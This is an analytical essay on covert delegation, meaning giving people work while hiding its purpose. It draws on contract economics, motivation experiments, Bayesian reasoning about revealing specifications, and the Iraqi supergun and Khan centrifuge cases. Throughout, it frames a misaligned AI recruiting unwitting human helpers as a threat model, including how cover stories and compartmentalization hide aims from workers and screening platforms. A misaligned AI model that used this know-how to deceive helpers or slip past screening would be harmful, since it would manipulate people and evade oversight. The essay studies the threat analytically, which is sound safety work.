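# The Tradeoff Between Secrecy and Task Specification in Covert Delegation

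## What is covert delegation, and what is traded against what?

Covert delegation is giving people work while hiding from them what the work is for. Governments do it in weapons programmes and espionage, criminal groups do it with couriers, and companies do it lawfully when they order parts for a product they haven't announced. The principal is the person or body that wants the work done and knows its purpose. The worker is whoever does the work, whether employee, contractor, courier or gig worker. Secrecy helps the principal because a worker who doesn't know a secret can't give it away and has no reason to object to it. But the worker also has less information to act on when the instructions don't cover a situation.

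The principal could be a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It might need people for things it cannot do itself, and many of them would presumably refuse if they knew. How much the need for secrecy would limit such a system is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from human principals.

A workshop receives an order for 200 mild steel tubes, each 600 mm long and 25 mm in outside diameter, with 2 mm walls and square-cut ends. The buyer sends these details in a drawing and a short sheet, but nobody tells the workshop what the tubes are for. The drawing and sheet together are the specification, which is everything the principal (here, the buyer) tells the worker (the workshop) about what to produce and how, except the purpose. The purpose is what the finished work is for. These tubes might be legs for school desks, or they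 might carry hot water through a heat exchanger, and both buyers could send the same specification. The workshop could meet every line of it and still ship tubes that the heat exchanger buyer can't use, because the saw leaves a small ridge of metal inside each cut end. The ridge is harmless in a desk leg but obstructs the flow in a heat exchanger.

Specification and purpose sometimes overlap. "Must hold water at ten bar" is a requirement on the tube, so it belongs to the specification, but it also reveals something about the use. Purposes also come in layers. The tubes are for a heat exchanger, the heat exchanger is for a plant, and the plant is for some product. A principal may talk freely about the heat exchanger and guard only the product, so the claim that a worker "didn't know the purpose" is incomplete unless we know which layer it refers to.

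### Who is asking, what for, and what else

The buyer of the tubes has three facts to protect. The buyer can hide who is asking by ordering through a cutout, an intermediary who keeps the principal and the worker from identifying each other. The buyer can hide what the work is for with a cover story, a false purpose such as building a playground climbing frame. The buyer can hide the other parts of the project through compartmentalization, dividing the project so that each person knows only what their own part requires. For example, a second workshop makes the end plates and a third does the welding, and none of the workshops knows about the others.

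A principal can hide any of these facts without hiding the others. The workshop may know only that the navy is buying. It may work for an anonymous client whose purpose is obvious. Or it may know the buyer and the use but not the other suppliers, which is probably normal for a subcontractor. The three facts are not fully independent, though. If the buyer makes only torpedoes, its name reveals the purpose, so a principal who cares only about hiding the purpose must hide the name as well.

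Practitioners use these words more loosely. A glossary published in 1976 by the U.S. Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies defines a cut-out as a person "used to conceal contact between members of a clandestine activity or organization". The tube workshop isn't a member, so this definition doesn't strictly cover it. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* describes a cut-out as a person or mechanism that creates a compartment between members of an operation, which makes the cut-out a tool of compartmentalization. This is reasonable in practice, since an intermediary between a buyer and two suppliers can hide all three from one another.

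"Cover" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The Senate committee defined it as a guise that conceals true affiliation and sponsorship, so mainly a way to hide who is asking. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines it as a false identity or a false explanation for one's actions, which includes hiding the purpose too. From here on, "cover story" means only the false explanation. To support false identities, intelligence services use companies of two kinds listed by the Senate committee. "Notionals" are fictitious companies that exist on paper as somebody's supposed employer or sponsor, while "proprietaries" are controlled by intelligence services but can do real business. A proprietary could order the tubes and pay for them.

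The definitions of compartmentalization agree better. The CIA describes it as limiting access to people with a "need-to-know", and the Senate committee described special channels open only to people with a specific need and a special clearance. Both describe restricting information to people who know that a secret exists. The workshop has no clearance and may not suspect that there is a secret. Applying evidence from a security-cleared project to a workshop like this one therefore requires some care.

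### What studies of secret groups measure

The large body of research on covert groups includes what criminologists call the efficiency/security tradeoff, the choice a covert group faces between coordinating well and staying hidden. This resembles the tradeoff in the tube order, but I would be wary of treating the two as the same.

*Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014) reviewed the field and found that what a group keeps secret, and from whom, "is rarely specified". Identities, aims and activities may all be secret, or only some of them, and the risks differ in each case. Researchers have applied the word "covert" to terrorists, drug users, swingers, Freemasons and suffragettes, who weren't all hiding the same thing. Studies tend to measure how well a group hides its members rather than its purpose, mainly because of the data available. Researchers usually have records of who communicated with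 whom, who is related to whom, or who attended the same event. From these they can work out how exposed each member is if the police arrest another, but not what each member knows about the group's purpose. For example, a map of a drug ring in which each person deals with only two others shows that identities are well protected, but everyone on it may know that the cargo is cocaine.

"Efficiency" has a similar problem. Oliver warns that in this literature it largely means ease of communication, so it doesn't measure whether anyone did the job properly. Only a few of the studies in the review had a proxy for results, such as the number of casualties or suicide attacks, and those measures don't help with tubes.

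Many of these groups may also lack the principal that covert delegation presupposes, someone who decides what each worker hears. A smuggling ring that grew up among cousins and school friends, for example, may have no such person. Oliver notes that covert networks are often described as though somebody had designed them, without evidence that members can plan or even see the overall structure. A guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, likewise attributes the claim of a tradeoff between secrecy and efficiency to "some", and adds that real networks vary with their strategies, their circumstances and the difficulty of building a network to plan.

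Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, come closer, because they treat the problem as one of information. In their economic model, spreading information widely through a criminal organization can make it more efficient internally but more vulnerable to law enforcement. Depending on the balance between the two, the better structure may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells. But the gain they emphasise is cooperation, in an organization that has to sustain itself. The tube workshop already cooperates, and would gladly file off the ridge if it knew that the ridge mattered.

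### Silence, false purposes and half-knowledge

If a buyer doesn't say what the tubes are for, the workshop knows it is missing that information, and the foreman can ask, guess, or stick to the sheet. If the buyer says they are for a climbing frame, the workshop believes it knows the purpose and will fill gaps to suit a climbing frame. It might round off the outer edges so that children don't cut themselves, and ignore the bore. A cover story can therefore damage the work more than silence does, although it also heads off questions that silence would invite. A cover story closer to the truth does less damage but hides less.

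Cover stories also need upkeep. The Senate committee's glossary defines "backstopping" as the CIA's term for arranging verification of a cover in case someone inquires. Giving no explanation needs no such support, at least where that is normal. Many workshops, for example, cut tube every day without being told what it is for.

A witting worker knows the purpose of the work, and an unwitting worker does not. Real people are often somewhere in between. In an interview, as the Senate committee defines it, the person knows that he or she is giving information but often does not know the interviewer's true connection or purposes. Such a person understands the task completely but not its purpose.

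IC3's *Money Mules*, a 2021 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, classifies money mules by how much they know. A money mule moves funds, often the proceeds of crime, on someone else's behalf. Unwitting mules generally believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are willfully blind, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know their role and take part in the scheme. IC3's "witting" mule is thus closer to a worker who suspects than to one who has the facts, and statistics that use the label should be read accordingly. Workers also learn more as they work, which a principal cannot undo, and IC3 observes that witting mules generally began as unwitting ones.

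How much a worker's suspicion harms the principal depends on what the principal fears. If the fear is that workers will tell an enemy or a competitor, a loyal worker who guesses the purpose and keeps quiet does little harm. But if the fear is that workers will refuse or go to the police, the guess alone may be enough to end the work. A government building a weapon in wartime mostly has the first worry. Someone who recruits mules through fake romances has the second, and so would a misaligned AI whose aims its helpers would reject.

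### The tradeoff

Suppose the tubes really are for a heat exchanger, and the buyer wants to keep that quiet. The less a worker knows about the use, the more the specification must spell out. The workshop won't think about the inside of the tube unprompted, so the buyer adds a line telling it to remove all burrs from the bore, then lines about flushing out the cutting oil and doing a pressure test. A machinist who knew the use might have done these things without being told, or at least asked about them.

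The other half of the tradeoff is that a more detailed specification may reveal more of the secret. With those three lines added, a competent machinist can tell that fluid will run through the tubes under pressure, so the buyer gets better tubes but gives away part of the secret. How much a line reveals depends on what it says and what the reader already knows. A line about the colour of the paint, for example, would have revealed very little.

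The buyer's third option is to leave out the extra lines and accept worse work. The buyer could order 300 tubes and scrap the bad ones, or pay someone who knows the purpose to clean the bores afterwards. This is sensible when a bad tube is cheap and easy to spot, but not when the defect appears only after assembly or there is time for only one attempt.

A principal also can't write extra lines to correct a mistake they haven't noticed. If the buyer types 52 mm on the drawing instead of 25 mm, a workshop that knew what the tubes had to fit might call to check. This is error-catching, in which a worker notices that an instruction, input or result is wrong for what the project needs.

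The tradeoff is weak if not knowing the purpose does little harm to the work, or if detailed instructions would reveal little about it. If the tubes are a standard catalogue item, the workshop needs little more than a part number. If the extra lines of the specification would suit a hundred different products, the buyer can include them all and reveal almost nothing. The tradeoff is strong when the work calls for judgement that depends on the use and the instructions that could replace this judgement are specific to that use.

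Covert delegation does not require a criminal purpose. Oliver reproduces a grid that separates covert from illegal, with German spies in Iraq as an example of the covert and legal. An order that doesn't state its purpose is not always covert delegation, either. A furniture maker who orders desk legs will also write an imperfect specification sheet and get some legs back wrong. But the furniture maker is free to explain everything, so the only difficulty is deciding what to mention, how to word it, and how much time to spend on it. When the sheet leaves a gap, the workshop calls and the furniture maker spends a few minutes answering. The buyer of the heat-exchanger tubes gets the same call and has to decide how much to tell the workshop.

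## Why does a worker who does not know the purpose do worse work?

The workshop calls the buyer of the heat-exchanger tubes because the drawing leaves something unspecified. A better drawing would reduce the calls, but even the best one would not end them. Economists who study contracts have explained why.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the worker will receive for every action in every situation that might come up. It then collects the reasons nobody manages to write one. People can't foresee every situation. Foreseeing more of them, and drafting a clause for each, costs time and money that the clause may not be worth. Some conditions are hard to describe without ambiguity, or too expensive for a court to check. For example, an order for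 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but the buyer surely doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to promise a delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop. The paper is mainly for AI researchers, who have similar trouble defining a reward for a machine, but its account of human contracts doesn't depend on that.

One reason on their list closely fits covert delegation. Someone with private information about a contingency may leave it out of the contract because a clause covering it would reveal the information. In the economic models, that information is valuable in the bargaining itself. The tube buyer has a different motive for leaving out the line about burrs, but the order is incomplete in the same way.

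Ordinary buyers can leave gaps in a specification because they can fill them later, either by renegotiating once they know more or by leaving the matter to a court. Both remedies could expose a secretive principal's purpose. Renegotiating means discussing what the buyer needs, and a judge deciding whether burred tubes were acceptable would probably begin by asking what they were for.

Herbert Simon described another option in his 1951 paper *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. A customer who buys a finished service has to fix its details in advance, whereas an employer pays a wage and the worker accepts whatever instructions the employer later picks from an agreed range. In Simon's model, this suits an employer who doesn't yet know which task will turn out best, provided that the worker doesn't much mind which it is. The employer doesn't have to explain the instructions, so a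 covert principal could keep the purpose secret and decide open points as they come up. But the principal can only decide the points they hear about, and a machinist who doesn't know the purpose has no reason to mention the ridge.

### Filling gaps

A worker who doesn't know the purpose will still fill most gaps in the instructions sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from AI research, in which a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room ignores a vase in its path. A person with an equivalent contract walks around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She expects to pay for the damage or lose her job if she breaks it, and she would probably feel ashamed as well. Law and custom in effect add terms to every agreement, and she can work out what they require without knowing what is in the boxes.

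Then they vary the story. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and she can't move it all in time without knocking over the vase, she should knock it over. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, it is much less clear what she should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use these cases to argue that no fixed rule, such as "minimize your impact", can replace judgement. A carrier who doesn't know what is in the boxes will walk around the vase every time, which is a serious mistake when patients urgently need the equipment inside.

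The work therefore suffers only where the instructions leave a gap and the usual way of filling it is wrong for this use. The workshop would follow trade custom and not ship bent or rusty tubes, but it wouldn't clean out the bore if most customers don't care about it.

Adding lines to fill those gaps can cause a problem besides what the lines reveal. The same paper reports a result from the economics of incentives that strong rewards for the parts of a job an employer can measure draw effort away from the parts it can't. For example, a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs may get mechanics who mislead customers about which repairs they need. If the buyer pays only for tubes that pass a list of twelve checks, the workshop will probably concentrate on those twelve. It is then more likely to miss a thirteenth problem, unless somebody there knows enough about the use to look for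 it.

Human workers may lose less from a hidden purpose than AI workers would. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) write in *Teaming Up with AI* that AI agents lack the built-in common sense and standards that guide a human worker when instructions are ambiguous. However, they take this claim from Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell (2018) without testing it, and the difference has probably narrowed since then.

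### Catching errors

The principal may also write an instruction that is wrong. A worker can spot some errors without knowing the purpose, such as a diameter given as 25 mm on the drawing and 52 mm on the sheet, or a wall thicker than the tube's radius. A very unusual request might also prompt a question. But if both documents mistakenly give 52 mm, only someone who knows what the tube has to fit can catch the error. Workers have the same problem when checking results. A clerk who adds up a column of figures can recheck the addition, but can't see that the total is absurd without knowing what the figures count.

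An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A project has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of a faulty instruction, so on average one instruction will be faulty. The principal corrects every fault that a worker catches, but a single uncaught fault ruins the project.

If a project has 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of a fault, workers who catch 80% of the faults leave a 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance of an uncaught fault at each step. The chance that all 20 steps go well is then 0.99^20, or about 82%. If workers catch only 20%, the chance of an uncaught fault at each step rises to 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the project succeeds about 44% of the time. If they catch none, it succeeds about 36% of the time, so catching 20% of faults is not much better than catching none.

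The length of the project matters a great deal:

| Number of steps (invented example) | Chance of success if workers catch 80% of faults | Chance of success if workers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 2% |

A principal can recover part of the loss by inspecting the work. If the principal checks every finished step in the 20-step project and finds half of the faults that the workers missed, the two figures rise to about 90% and 67%. But inspection takes the principal's time, and the principal must be able to access the work and judge it.

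Multiplying the steps together like this is correct only if a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another, and workers notice faults independently. Real mistakes often have a common source. If the buyer misremembers the size of the heat exchanger, for example, every instruction based on it is wrong. In an extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 20 instructions are wrong and a 95% chance that they are all right, so each step still has a 5% chance of a fault. If either all the workers notice or none does, the project succeeds 99% of the time when the chance of noticing is 80%, and 96% when it is 20%. The gap between well-informed and badly informed workers shrinks from 38 percentage points to three. If each worker notices independently, the gap almost disappears, because only one of the twenty needs to raise the alarm.

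It matters whether workers miss the same things, and compartmentalization makes it more likely that they do because it withholds the same knowledge from all of them. If one workshop can't see a fault, the next probably can't either.

Treating the steps as independent also leaves out faults that lie between them. The tubes and the end plates can each match their own drawings and still not fit together. Neither workshop could have found this mistake alone, and a project whose workers know only their own parts will presumably carry more of these mismatches through to assembly. Leaving them out makes 44% too optimistic, although the calculation also errs toward pessimism by giving each fault only one chance of discovery. In practice, a welder who can't get a tube into its hole has found the tube cutter's error, perhaps in time to correct it.

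Finally, workers can introduce faults as well as remove them. If the workers who catch 20% of faults also spoil 2% of the correct steps, for example by adapting them to a cover story, the chance of success falls from 44% to about 30%.

All of this depends on the 80% and 20% figures, which are made up. None of the experiments described below planted a wrong instruction and compared how often workers noticed it when they knew the purpose and when they didn't. Knowing the purpose very plausibly helps, and in a case like the 52 mm tube it is hard to see how it could fail to, but how much it helps across a whole project is unknown.

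### Adapting when conditions change

An instruction can also be right when the principal writes it and wrong by the time the worker gets to it. Suppose the instruction calls for tube with 2 mm walls, but the mill runs out and the workshop has only 1.6 mm and 2.5 mm in stock. For desk legs, the thicker tube is an easy substitute. In the heat exchanger, the thicker tube would leave a narrower bore and the thinner one might not withstand the pressure, so the workshop should perhaps wait for the 2 mm tube.

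This kind of problem is common in work that people control from a distance, such as air traffic, nuclear power and military operations. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) cites a field study of technicians using an expert system that was supposed to direct them through a problem. In 78% of cases, the correct path departed from the one the designers had planned. The paper also cites research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators keep following the procedure after it has stopped fitting the situation, while others depart from it without the knowledge they need to reach the goal. A worker who doesn't know the purpose has to risk one of these errors. The workshop could send nothing because the sheet specifies 2 mm, or it could send the 2.5 mm tube without knowing whether it will work.

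Armies have tried to address this problem by issuing orders with a commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve and why, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods tested how well such statements work in four U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff received a brigade order and wrote their own orders from it, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then drew up their plans and briefed them back.

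After reading all the orders, an investigator invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company couldn't complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described how he expected his company commanders to respond, and each company commander worked through the same surprises aloud on videotape. The battalion commander then watched the tapes and judged whether their responses matched what he expected.

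Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders counted 17 of them (53%) as matches. Shattuck and Woods removed three in which the company commander had misread the situation and matched only by luck, and three in which the answers were quite different but the battalion commander had been generous because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 of 32, or 34%.

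The officers who matched generally began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Most of those who didn't match never mentioned the intent. One planned a move he didn't have time to complete. A few refused to act until they had more information, and some stuck to their assigned mission while an event on an adjacent part of the battlefield threatened the whole operation.

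Every officer in the exercise had been told the purpose, so the 34% match rate can't show how much worse they would have done without knowing it. Withholding the purpose could have eliminated at most the 11 matches in this exercise, and probably fewer, since officers sometimes matched by luck. Many of the failures had other causes, such as poor tactical knowledge or a reluctance to act under uncertainty, that explaining the purpose would not have fixed.

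Successful officers mentioned the intent, which is mild evidence that they used it, but better officers may also just be more likely to read their orders carefully. Success meant matching the battalion commander's own answer, so a company commander who had a better idea would have counted as a failure. That standard is suitable for judging whether a subordinate acts as the principal would wish, but not whether the work turned out well.

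### Suggesting better methods

A worker who knows only the specification can suggest a cheaper way to meet it, but has to know the purpose to suggest a different specification. For example, if the workshop knows it is making a heat exchanger, it might point out that copper conducts heat much better than steel, or that another supplier sells a finished heat exchanger of about the right size. If it thinks it is making a climbing frame, it will not bring up either point.

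This loss is particularly hard to see. A badly made tube eventually leaks, but if nobody suggests a better material, the buyer may go on believing that steel was the best choice. The best-known example of workers contributing such ideas is Richard Feynman's recollection that a wartime computing group at Los Alamos improved its methods and worked far faster once it learned what its calculations were for. None of the experiments here gave workers a method they could improve, so they do not test this effect.

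### Effort

Of the five mechanisms, experimenters have tested effort most directly. It differs from the others because a worker can try hard without knowing the purpose, and knowing it can only give them a reason to try.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people from the United States and India on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers marked cells in medical images by clicking the centre of each one. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid ten cents, the next nine, and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

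Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned workers to three groups. The first was told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who had more images than they could label. The second got the same instructions, but with the cells described only as "objects of interest" and no reason for the work. The third also got no reason, and was told that nobody would keep their labels.

Among the workers who knew the purpose, 80.6% completed at least one image, against 76.2% of those given no reason, and 45.6% labelled five or more, against 37.1%. Both differences were statistically significant. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Averaged over workers, those who knew the purpose marked 67.6% of cells to within two pixels of the centre, against 65.1% for those given no reason. But a regression on all the images put the difference at 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be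 chance. The difference was 3.9 points among the Americans, which was borderline significant, and slightly negative among the Indians. Workers who knew that their labels would be thrown away were less accurate by about seven points, so being told that the work is pointless evidently affects accuracy differently from being given no reason.

In this study, then, telling workers the purpose led more people to take part and do more work, but it brought little or no improvement in quality. The group that heard the purpose was also thanked for its help, and the other two weren't, so part of the effect may come from the thanks. Accuracy is known only for people who finished an image, and the ones who gave up might have been the careless ones. Some of the uninformed workers guessed at the purpose. One wrote, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells", and another suggested that the employer could use workers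 like them for similar images in pathology. Guesses like these would make the groups more alike and the measured effects smaller.

The larger limitation for covert delegation is that the instructions were complete. Every worker watched a video and passed a quiz before starting, and the task was the same whether the objects were tumour cells or raisins. The instructions had no errors to catch and no gaps that only a medical reader could have filled. This was probably the kind of work that people can do nearly as well without knowing its purpose. The result is good evidence about how knowing the purpose affects effort, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge helps workers catch errors.

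Chandler and Kapelner note that, where the two are comparable, their findings match an earlier laboratory experiment in which students assembled Lego. It is less clear whether a rerun on the same platform would give the same result today. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people on Mechanical Turk and two rival platforms 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", to show that Mechanical Turk data is poor. This doesn't undermine the old result, because Kay tested questionnaires rather than image labelling, and the workers of 2012 found about 91% of the cells under a looser standard of accuracy. But if many workers now answer without reading, they won't read the purpose either.

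The larger effects in this literature come from letting workers meet someone who benefits from their work. Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, studied 39 paid callers who raised money from a university's alumni, some of it for scholarships. Seventeen of them read a letter from a scholarship student and then spent about five minutes asking him questions. Twelve read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten did neither. The researchers compared a week of work two weeks before the meeting with a week of work a month after it.

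The callers who met the student went from 108 minutes on the phone to 261, and from $186 in donations to $503, which the paper reports as increases of 142% and 171%. The callers who only read the letter barely changed (143 minutes to 147, and $252 to $254). The figures for callers who did neither rose somewhat, but not significantly.

This is a very large effect for a ten-minute session, and the sample is small. The callers who met the student also started with the lowest averages, although these initial differences weren't significant, and who met him depended on whose shifts coincided with his visits. The more relevant result here is that the letter, which told callers in detail what their work was for, had no detectable effect. If the letter really did nothing, the extra effort came from meeting a person, and a principal shouldn't expect it from merely stating the purpose.

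Grant's later paper, *The significance of task significance* (2008), reports three field experiments. In the first, callers who read stories about the good that such work did improved on their earlier performance and outperformed two comparison groups. Written accounts can therefore work. The letter group in the 2007 paper had only a dozen callers, so chance is probably enough to explain why the two papers disagree. *Task Significance and Performance*, a survey of working adults, found that people who considered their work significant also reported performing better. But they were rating their own performance, and people who do well at a job may come to think more highly of it.

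In two laboratory experiments, Grant and colleagues had students edit job application letters for a fellow student called Eric. Among 30 participants, those who had chatted with Eric beforehand spent 31 minutes on the letters, and those who hadn't spent 24. In the larger experiment, with 122 participants, the time spent depended both on whether they had seen Eric and on whether he needed the job to pay his rent or just wanted spending money. Both experiments measured time spent, so a student who worked longer and introduced new mistakes would have counted as a success. The donations that callers raised are a better measure of good work, but a caller who dials longer will raise more money without being any better at the job.

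Eric was an accomplice of the researchers, and the letters weren't his. Chandler and Kapelner's images were ten doctored look-alikes, and their real aim was to measure the workers' effort. In both studies, people worked longer for a purpose that was largely a cover story. So a principal who hides the real purpose doesn't necessarily lose effort, as long as workers care about the false one. If the real purpose would repel them, hiding it may well get more effort than honesty would. But a machinist who wants to help with a playground won't know from that alone that the tubes should be 25 mm wide.

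## When does a precise specification reveal the purpose?

Every line of a specification is evidence about the purpose. A request to remove burrs from a tube's bore suggests that the tube will carry fluid, even if the buyer never mentions fluid, because people buying tubes for heat exchangers make this request far more often than people buying them for desk legs.

Other details of an order also give evidence of its purpose. A tight tolerance, meaning a small permitted error in a dimension, is more likely if the part has to seal or spin. A costly alloy is more likely if ordinary steel would corrode or burst. An order for two hundred tubes suggests one piece of equipment, while an order for twenty thousand suggests a furniture factory. Delivery to a freight agent is more likely if the buyer wants to hide the destination from the workshop, though plenty of ordinary exporters use freight agents.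 A ban on questions is more likely if the answers would cause trouble, but companies with unannounced products ban questions too.

### How fast the evidence adds up

Under Bayes' rule, reading a requirement multiplies the workshop's odds that the order serves a harmful end by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often harmful orders contain the requirement, divided by how often harmless ones do.

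Every number in the example that follows is invented. One order in 1,000 serves a harmful end. Half of the harmful orders have an oddly tight tolerance, half specify an oddly costly alloy, and half ban questions about the use. Each of these features appears in only 5% of harmless orders, so each is ten times likelier if the order is harmful. For now, assume that they occur independently within each kind of order. In a million orders, the workshop would find:

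| What the order contains | Harmful orders | Harmless orders | Chance that such an order is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Tight tolerance | 500 | 49,950 | 1% |
| Tight tolerance and costly alloy | 250 | about 2,500 | 9% |
| Tight tolerance, costly alloy and a ban on questions | 125 | about 125 | 50% |

One odd requirement is therefore almost no evidence of harm, while an order with three is as likely to be harmful as not. If 9% of the orders a workshop reported were harmful, it would accuse about ten harmless customers for each harmful one. A platform that screens the tasks AI systems post for people would have the same problem. The strictest rule in the table, which reports only orders with all three features, misses 875 of the 1,000 harmful orders.

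A requirement can be very unusual and still reveal nothing about the purpose. If one order in 10,000 asks for purple paint, and harmful buyers ask for it as often as other buyers do, the request doesn't change the probability that the order is harmful. That probability also depends on how common harmful orders are to begin with. If only one order in 100,000 were harmful, an order with all three features would still have just a 1% chance of being harmful.

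An innocent explanation weakens the inference by making the requirement common among harmless orders. Suppose the workshop knows from years of dealing with this buyer that it bans questions about every product until the launch. The ban is then about as likely with a harmless order as with a harmful one, so its likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1 and the chance of harm drops from 50% to 9%. An explanation that the buyer merely asserts should count for less, because a harmful buyer would presumably offer one too.

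The 50% figure also assumes that the three features are independent evidence. Tubes that hold high pressure may need both the tight tolerance and the costly alloy, whether they are for a weapon or a chemical plant, so the alloy adds less evidence once the workshop has seen the tolerance. If the alloy is then only 1.5 times as likely in a harmful order as in a harmless one, the three features together give about a 13% probability that the order is harmful. Allowing for the innocent explanation of the ban as well lowers this to about 1.5%.

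The evidence may also be split among several recipients. If three workshops each receive one odd requirement, each will put the chance that the work has the secret purpose at 1%. Someone who saw all three orders and knew they belonged together could put it at 50%.

Workshops don't have these ratios. A machinist has to know something about weapons to see that a tolerance is ten times more likely in a weapon, so the same specification sheet could alarm an engineer and mean nothing to a machinist.

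### The Iraqi supergun

In the late 1980s Iraq was building an enormous gun designed by Gerald Bull, whose company, Space Research Corporation (SRC), was in Belgium. Two British steel firms, Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters, made sections of the barrel, supposedly as petrochemical pipe. The judge Sir Richard Scott later examined the affair in his inquiry into British exports to Iraq, and The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) printed long extracts from his report.

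People at Walter Somers grew suspicious almost at once. In July 1988 the Security Service noted that SRC had asked a firm, apparently Walter Somers, for two steel tubes 605 mm across, one 6 metres long and the other 12 metres. The firm had reported the approach to the Defence Intelligence Staff, partly because SRC had not said who the customer was or what the tubes were for.

According to that note, Bill Weir, a scientific officer at the Ministry of Defence, looked at the specifications and thought the tubes were probably pressure vessels or gun barrels, and that a nuclear use was possible but unlikely. The government's later version left out the gun barrels. In a written answer (Hansard, 1991), the defence minister Alan Clark told MPs that two telephone calls in June 1988 between Walter Somers and the ministry's metallurgist had established that the tubes were "almost certainly pressure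 vessels of some kind whose function was unclear". Scott didn't settle which account was right. He wrote that if the ministry did think of gun barrels, it was a serious omission not to tell the Department of Trade and Industry, which issued export licences.

The specification for the steel also gave reason for doubt. Peter Lilley, the trade secretary, told MPs he understood that a change in the specification had led the Conservative MP Sir Hal Miller to approach the department on Walter Somers's behalf (Hansard, 1990). Miller himself said British companies were worried because Iraq's specifications for the piping didn't match its purported use, according to *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker* (US Embassy, London). The companies could reach this view without recognising a gun, as long as they knew what petrochemical pipe normally looks like.

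Walter Somers also told the trade department that somebody had approached the company about aiming equipment, which petrochemical pipe doesn't need. Officials replied that they would not license such equipment. Lilley explained in Hansard that they took no further action "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders". He added that the gun orders had carried the number of a genuine Iraqi petrochemical project, PC2.

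Sheffield Forgemasters' explanation for its tubes fitted them quite well. In July 1988 it asked whether it needed a licence to send Iraq tubes for the polymerisation of polyethylene. Lilley's predecessor, Nicholas Ridley, told the House that this process runs at very high pressure (Hansard). Such a plant would need very strong tubes, so their strength was little evidence that they were for a gun. After the scandal broke, the firm's chief executive, Phillip Wright, still insisted that the order was for a pipeline. He told reporters that a gun made from the pieces "would probably blow itself to pieces" (Los Angeles Times, *British Firm Denies Making 'Super Gun' for Iraq*).

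The trade department told both firms that they needed no licence, which Lord Waddington, speaking for the government, conceded was wrong (Hansard, 1992). Scott found that the department had made no written record of what Miller and Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers had told it, so its licensing officials couldn't connect the Walter Somers order with the Forgemasters one. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) also lists his finding that the department did know in June 1988 that the Walter Somers order had "possible military implications". The government had several of the clues, from two firms and an MP, but nobody there put them together.

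Production went on for almost two more years. David James, chairman of the company that owned Walter Somers, told the inquiry that on a routine visit to the works he noticed three odd pipes among many ordinary ones, and that one had a "thumping great muzzle like a strip-cartoon siege gun". *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'* (Connett, 1993) reports that the managing director, Peter Mitchell, told James that the pipes were for an Iraqi petrochemical plant and that the authorities had cleared them. James made further inquiries, became more worried and telephoned MI6, the foreign intelligence service. He said he then used banking contacts to find that Forgemasters was making parts for a much bigger gun, which MI6 had been hunting for across Europe. This is James's own account, and he admitted that he had earlier kept his MI6 links from a committee of MPs.

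On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport detained eight tubes, which they seized after defence experts identified them as gun parts. Opposition MPs said that 44 others had already gone to Iraq. Ridley said that nobody could build a complete full-sized gun from what Britain had supplied, but the project had made some progress. After the Gulf War, according to the Federation of American Scientists, UN teams destroyed a smaller 350 mm gun and components of the 1,000 mm one.

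SRC's secrecy therefore failed with the first firm within weeks, in large part because of the specification. The firm told officials of its suspicion, but the work continued because they said it needed no licence.

### The Malaysian centrifuge factory

The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan supplied other countries with equipment for enriching uranium through a loose network of middlemen. One of them, the Dubai businessman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, arranged for the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering to make parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The parts were to go to Libya, and police told reporters that the company had built its factory in Shah Alam to fill this one order, worth US$3.4 million (Taipei Times, 2004).

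The fullest account of what the staff knew is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Tahir presented the order as legitimate, and the staff believed they were making petroleum and gas components for Dubai. SCOPE's parent company was in petroleum services, so this was ordinary work for them. They made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

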